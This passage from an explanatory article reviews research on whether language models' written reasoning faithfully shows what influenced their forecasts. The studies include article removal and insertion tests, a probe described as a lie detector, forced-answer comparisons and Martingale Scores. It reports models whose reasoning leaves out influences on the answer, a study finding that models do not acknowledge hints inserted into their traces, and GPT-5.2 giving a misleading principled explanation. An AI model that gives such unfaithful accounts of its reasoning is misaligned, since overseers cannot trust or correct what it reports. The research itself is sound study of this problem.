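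The test therefore gives moderate evidence that written reasoning can fail to show what influenced a forecast. The 23% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens, and it comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. An automated research system made by Goodfire, one of the two companies behind the study, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed its work.

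### Adding a misleading article

In the second test, Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet wrote the articles and also judged whether the reasoning mentioned them. The results look much better for the explanations:

| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
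| Forecast doesn't follow it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The 2.5% represents 12 questions. The researchers counted the model as mentioning the article on a question if any of its three answers did. This rule favors the model but barely affects the result. When they counted answers separately, 3.8% of the answers to questions where the model followed the article didn't mention it.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found similar openness in newer models. A simple system that searches once cited a false article as the reason for 95% of its forecasts.

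The removal and insertion tests measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. In the insertion test, the reasoning only had to mention the article, not report how much it mattered. A misleading article written for a particular question is also hard to overlook, while a real one may add only background. The percentages also have different denominators, so Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

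The insertion test also shows that a faithful explanation doesn't make a forecast trustworthy. The model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. Its explanations cited the misleading source, so many were at least partly faithful accounts of poorly supported forecasts. A reader could use such an explanation to find the bad source, but only by checking the source independently.

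### What the probe adds

Sarfati and colleagues then applied one of their probes, which estimate from the model's activations whether its answer will turn out right. They describe the probe as a lie detector. Across 1,792 cases from both tests, the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in stated confidence. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of all cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed.

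That name is too strong. The correlation of 0.565 can't be directly compared with the 0.215 for the wording, because the 0.565 also includes the insertion cases. The probe's estimate and the stated confidence are both numerical estimates of whether the answer is right, so they should correlate more strongly than confidence and wording do. The probe doesn't identify the article responsible, and it can't show whether a sentence in the explanation is false.

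The probe also adds little in this test. The stated confidence changed in all 107 cases, so anyone comparing the two forecasts could see the influence without a probe. The probe does show that the change was present in the model's internal state as well as in the number it wrote. That could help an auditor find influences that affect neither the stated confidence nor the reasoning, but this test doesn't include such cases.

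### Answering before reasoning

A third test checks whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section followed by the start of an answer, which forced it to answer immediately. They compared these answers with the ones it gave after reasoning normally, running each question ten times in each condition.

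| Question set | Forced answer matches the most common normal answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set and by less on the others. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before the reasoning begins. This fits their results on the 8B model, where a probe using only the prompt separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.76, roughly the same as that of the model's stated confidence after reasoning.

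The 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how often normal answers agree with each other, which the study doesn't report. The questions are open-ended, and the 8B model often gave different answers when asked the same question again. If two separate sets of ten normal runs shared their most common answer on only 75% of questions, 67% would be close to the maximum, and the reasoning would matter even less than it seems.

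The size of the accuracy gain is also uncertain. Sarfati and colleagues divided the 302 test questions into thirds by how widely the model's immediate answers were spread. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the third with the narrowest spread, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the third with the widest spread. These gains average a little over 3 points rather than 1.9, and Sarfati and colleagues don't explain the difference.

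More importantly, the test shows whether the model needed the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A doctor may recognize an illness at a glance and then correctly name the rash as the reason. Similarly, a model may use the vote and the mediation as it reads the Arvenna text, settle on an answer, and then report those reasons accurately.

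### Does reasoning mostly confirm the first guess?

If reasoning really weighs the evidence, it should sometimes move a forecast toward the model's first guess and sometimes away from it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this idea into a measure. They compare the belief a model expresses at the start of its reasoning with the one it expresses later, and fit a straight line:

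later belief − first belief = *M* × first belief + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, named after a property of rational belief. A rational forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind, because if they expect to be more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today. If a model's updates satisfy this property, *M* is zero. A positive *M* means that, relative to the average update, high first guesses tend to rise and low ones tend to fall.

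For example, suppose a model's first guesses on two questions are 0.3 and 0.7, and reasoning moves them to 0.26 and 0.74, so each forecast goes further in the direction it already leaned. The updates differ by 0.08 and the first guesses by 0.4, so *M* is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using three versions of the instructions. When the models reasoned step by step, all 18 combinations of model and instructions had positive scores, 15 of them significantly above zero. The average score was 0.037 for each step of reasoning, so the change in a forecast that starts at 0.9 is about 0.03 higher in one step than the change in a forecast that starts at 0.1. This small effect can build up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly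 from zero.

Sound reasoning can also produce a positive Martingale Score if a model's first guess is too cautious. Platt scaling in the AIA Forecaster, for example, moved forecasts away from 0.5 and improved their accuracy. The same adjustment would give a Martingale Score of about 0.27 if applied to forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. By contrast, errors in measuring the first belief lower the score, because when the measured belief is too high by chance, the next update looks too low.

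He and colleagues answer part of this objection by showing that setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. But this is a correlation across setups, most of which hardly beat a constant forecast of 0.5, so it doesn't show that entrenched reasoning caused the errors.

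The beliefs were also measured indirectly, by having GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and assign it a number between 0 and 1. Its numbers had a correlation of 0.88 with one human rater's and 0.72 with another's. The models tested are old by late 2026, and He and colleagues say they haven't systematically studied models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

### Do forecasts respond to news?

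An explanation may cite a news report that had no effect on the forecast. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* examines the related question of whether forecasts change when news arrives. The study paired Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items and asked six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a forecast before and after each item. It then compared each change with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period.

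The paper's main results don't support its conclusion that models often get the direction right. The models' stated forecasts agreed with the community's on direction (up, down or no change) between 22% and 35% of the time, while random guessing would agree a third of the time. The models did better when the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the best model then agreed with the community 49% of the time. Giving the two larger models all the earlier news instead of just the latest item made them less accurate.

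Several choices make these results hard to interpret:

- The models gave forecasts in whole steps from 1 to 10, but any movement by the community counted as a change. If the community went from 31% to 33%, a model that sensibly stayed at 3 was marked wrong.
- The researchers rescaled the community's forecasts with a formula that turns complete certainty into 0.73. A model that fully agreed with a confident community would therefore appear to disagree with it, so their results on the size of the changes deserve little weight.
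- They chose the news items by their similarity to forecasters' comments, so an item may not be what moved the community.

The gap between the two ways of asking still shows that a small model can sometimes recognize which way the news points without adjusting its probability to match. An explanation that describes the news correctly would then be a poor guide to what influenced the forecast. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't analyze the models' explanations.

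### Tests that disagree, and one that is more favorable

No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness doesn't consistently improve its results on others. Sarfati and colleagues took the design of their removal and insertion tests from *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing measures don't suit explanations that models give of their own answers. One difficulty is that asking for an explanation can change how well the model performs, so the explanation may not apply to the answer the model would otherwise have given.

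Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a different standard. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They show the observer, which is another language model, a question and the first model's answer. The observer then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

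(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 75% of the time without explanations and 83% with them, the score is 0.08/0.25, or 32%, which means the explanations removed about a third of the observer's errors.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. An explanation could help the observer just by mentioning facts that any sensible model would use. To check this, Mayne and colleagues also gave the observer explanations from other models that had reached the same answer. These helped less, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information specific to that model.

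But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

The datasets include some predictions about individuals, such as whether an employee will leave or a cancer will return, but no forecasts of news events, though the test would be easy to adapt to them. An observer could read the explanation for the 0.3 forecast at Arvenna, which relies on the mediation, and predict that the forecast will rise if the mediator resigns. If the model had copied the market price, the observer would be wrong. A good score would show that the explanations help observers predict the model's behavior,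 but it wouldn't prove that they describe the process inside the model, since two different processes can respond in the same way to a small set of changes.

### Why a long record of accuracy doesn't settle it

A record of hundreds of accurate forecasts shows that a model has information about the future, but the model could still be inventing its reasons. Some records also rule out certain ways the model could have produced its forecasts. Accuracy on a live test can't come from remembering the outcomes, and a forecaster that reliably beats the market price can't only be copying it.

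But this evidence is about the forecasts as a group. A model can beat the market because it has better base rates, yet cite injuries, votes or mediators in its explanations. It can also infer its answers to most questions but copy the market price on the one a reader cares about. Accuracy may not even reveal that forecasts relied on false evidence. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, average accuracy barely changed although many forecasts now followed false articles, because some of those articles happened to point toward what later occurred.

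### When the text does change the answer

Written reasoning can still affect the answer. Even in the forced-answer test, the model's most common answer after reasoning differed from its immediate answer on a third of the main test questions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests the effect directly by inserting a hint into the reasoning of three open models before they continue, then comparing 30,000 answers with hints to 15,000 without. It concludes that the reasoning affects the answer but that the models don't acknowledge this influence.

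Developers can also make the text part of the forecasting process. In *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), which forecasts numerical series, a language model writes an instruction that a separate forecasting model takes as input. The researchers replaced the size stated in the instruction with larger and smaller ones to check whether the forecast changed accordingly, and they conclude that the forecaster uses the text. Murphy's forecasting system similarly includes the notes it writes at each step in the input to the next.

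A text that affects the forecast may still leave out some of the model's reasons. The notes might record the strike vote and the mediation while the model also draws on a memory or a market price that it never writes down. Designs like these make it more likely that the stated reasons affect the forecast, but they don't rule out unstated ones.

### An argument that is worth checking anyway

An explanation can be sound and useful even if it had no part in producing the forecast. The port authority at Arvenna can check whether 88 percent of the members voted for a strike and whether the next meeting is still on. It can also judge whether those facts support a probability of 0.3.

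Explanations can also help other models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a model that corrects forecasts by GPT-5.1. It reduced one of the study's error measures by 9.3% when it was given the reasoning GPT-5.1 gave for its forecasts, and by 2.7% when it wasn't. The reasoning therefore contained useful information that the probability alone did not, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.1 used that information to make its forecasts.

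Faithfulness matters most when the situation changes. If the talks on March 17 collapse, a reader who trusts the explanation will expect the model's forecast to rise well above 0.3, because the explanation gave the talks as the main reason a strike was unlikely. But a model that had copied the market price would raise its forecast only if the price had risen. The port authority would do better to run the model again with the new facts than to infer the new forecast from the old explanation.
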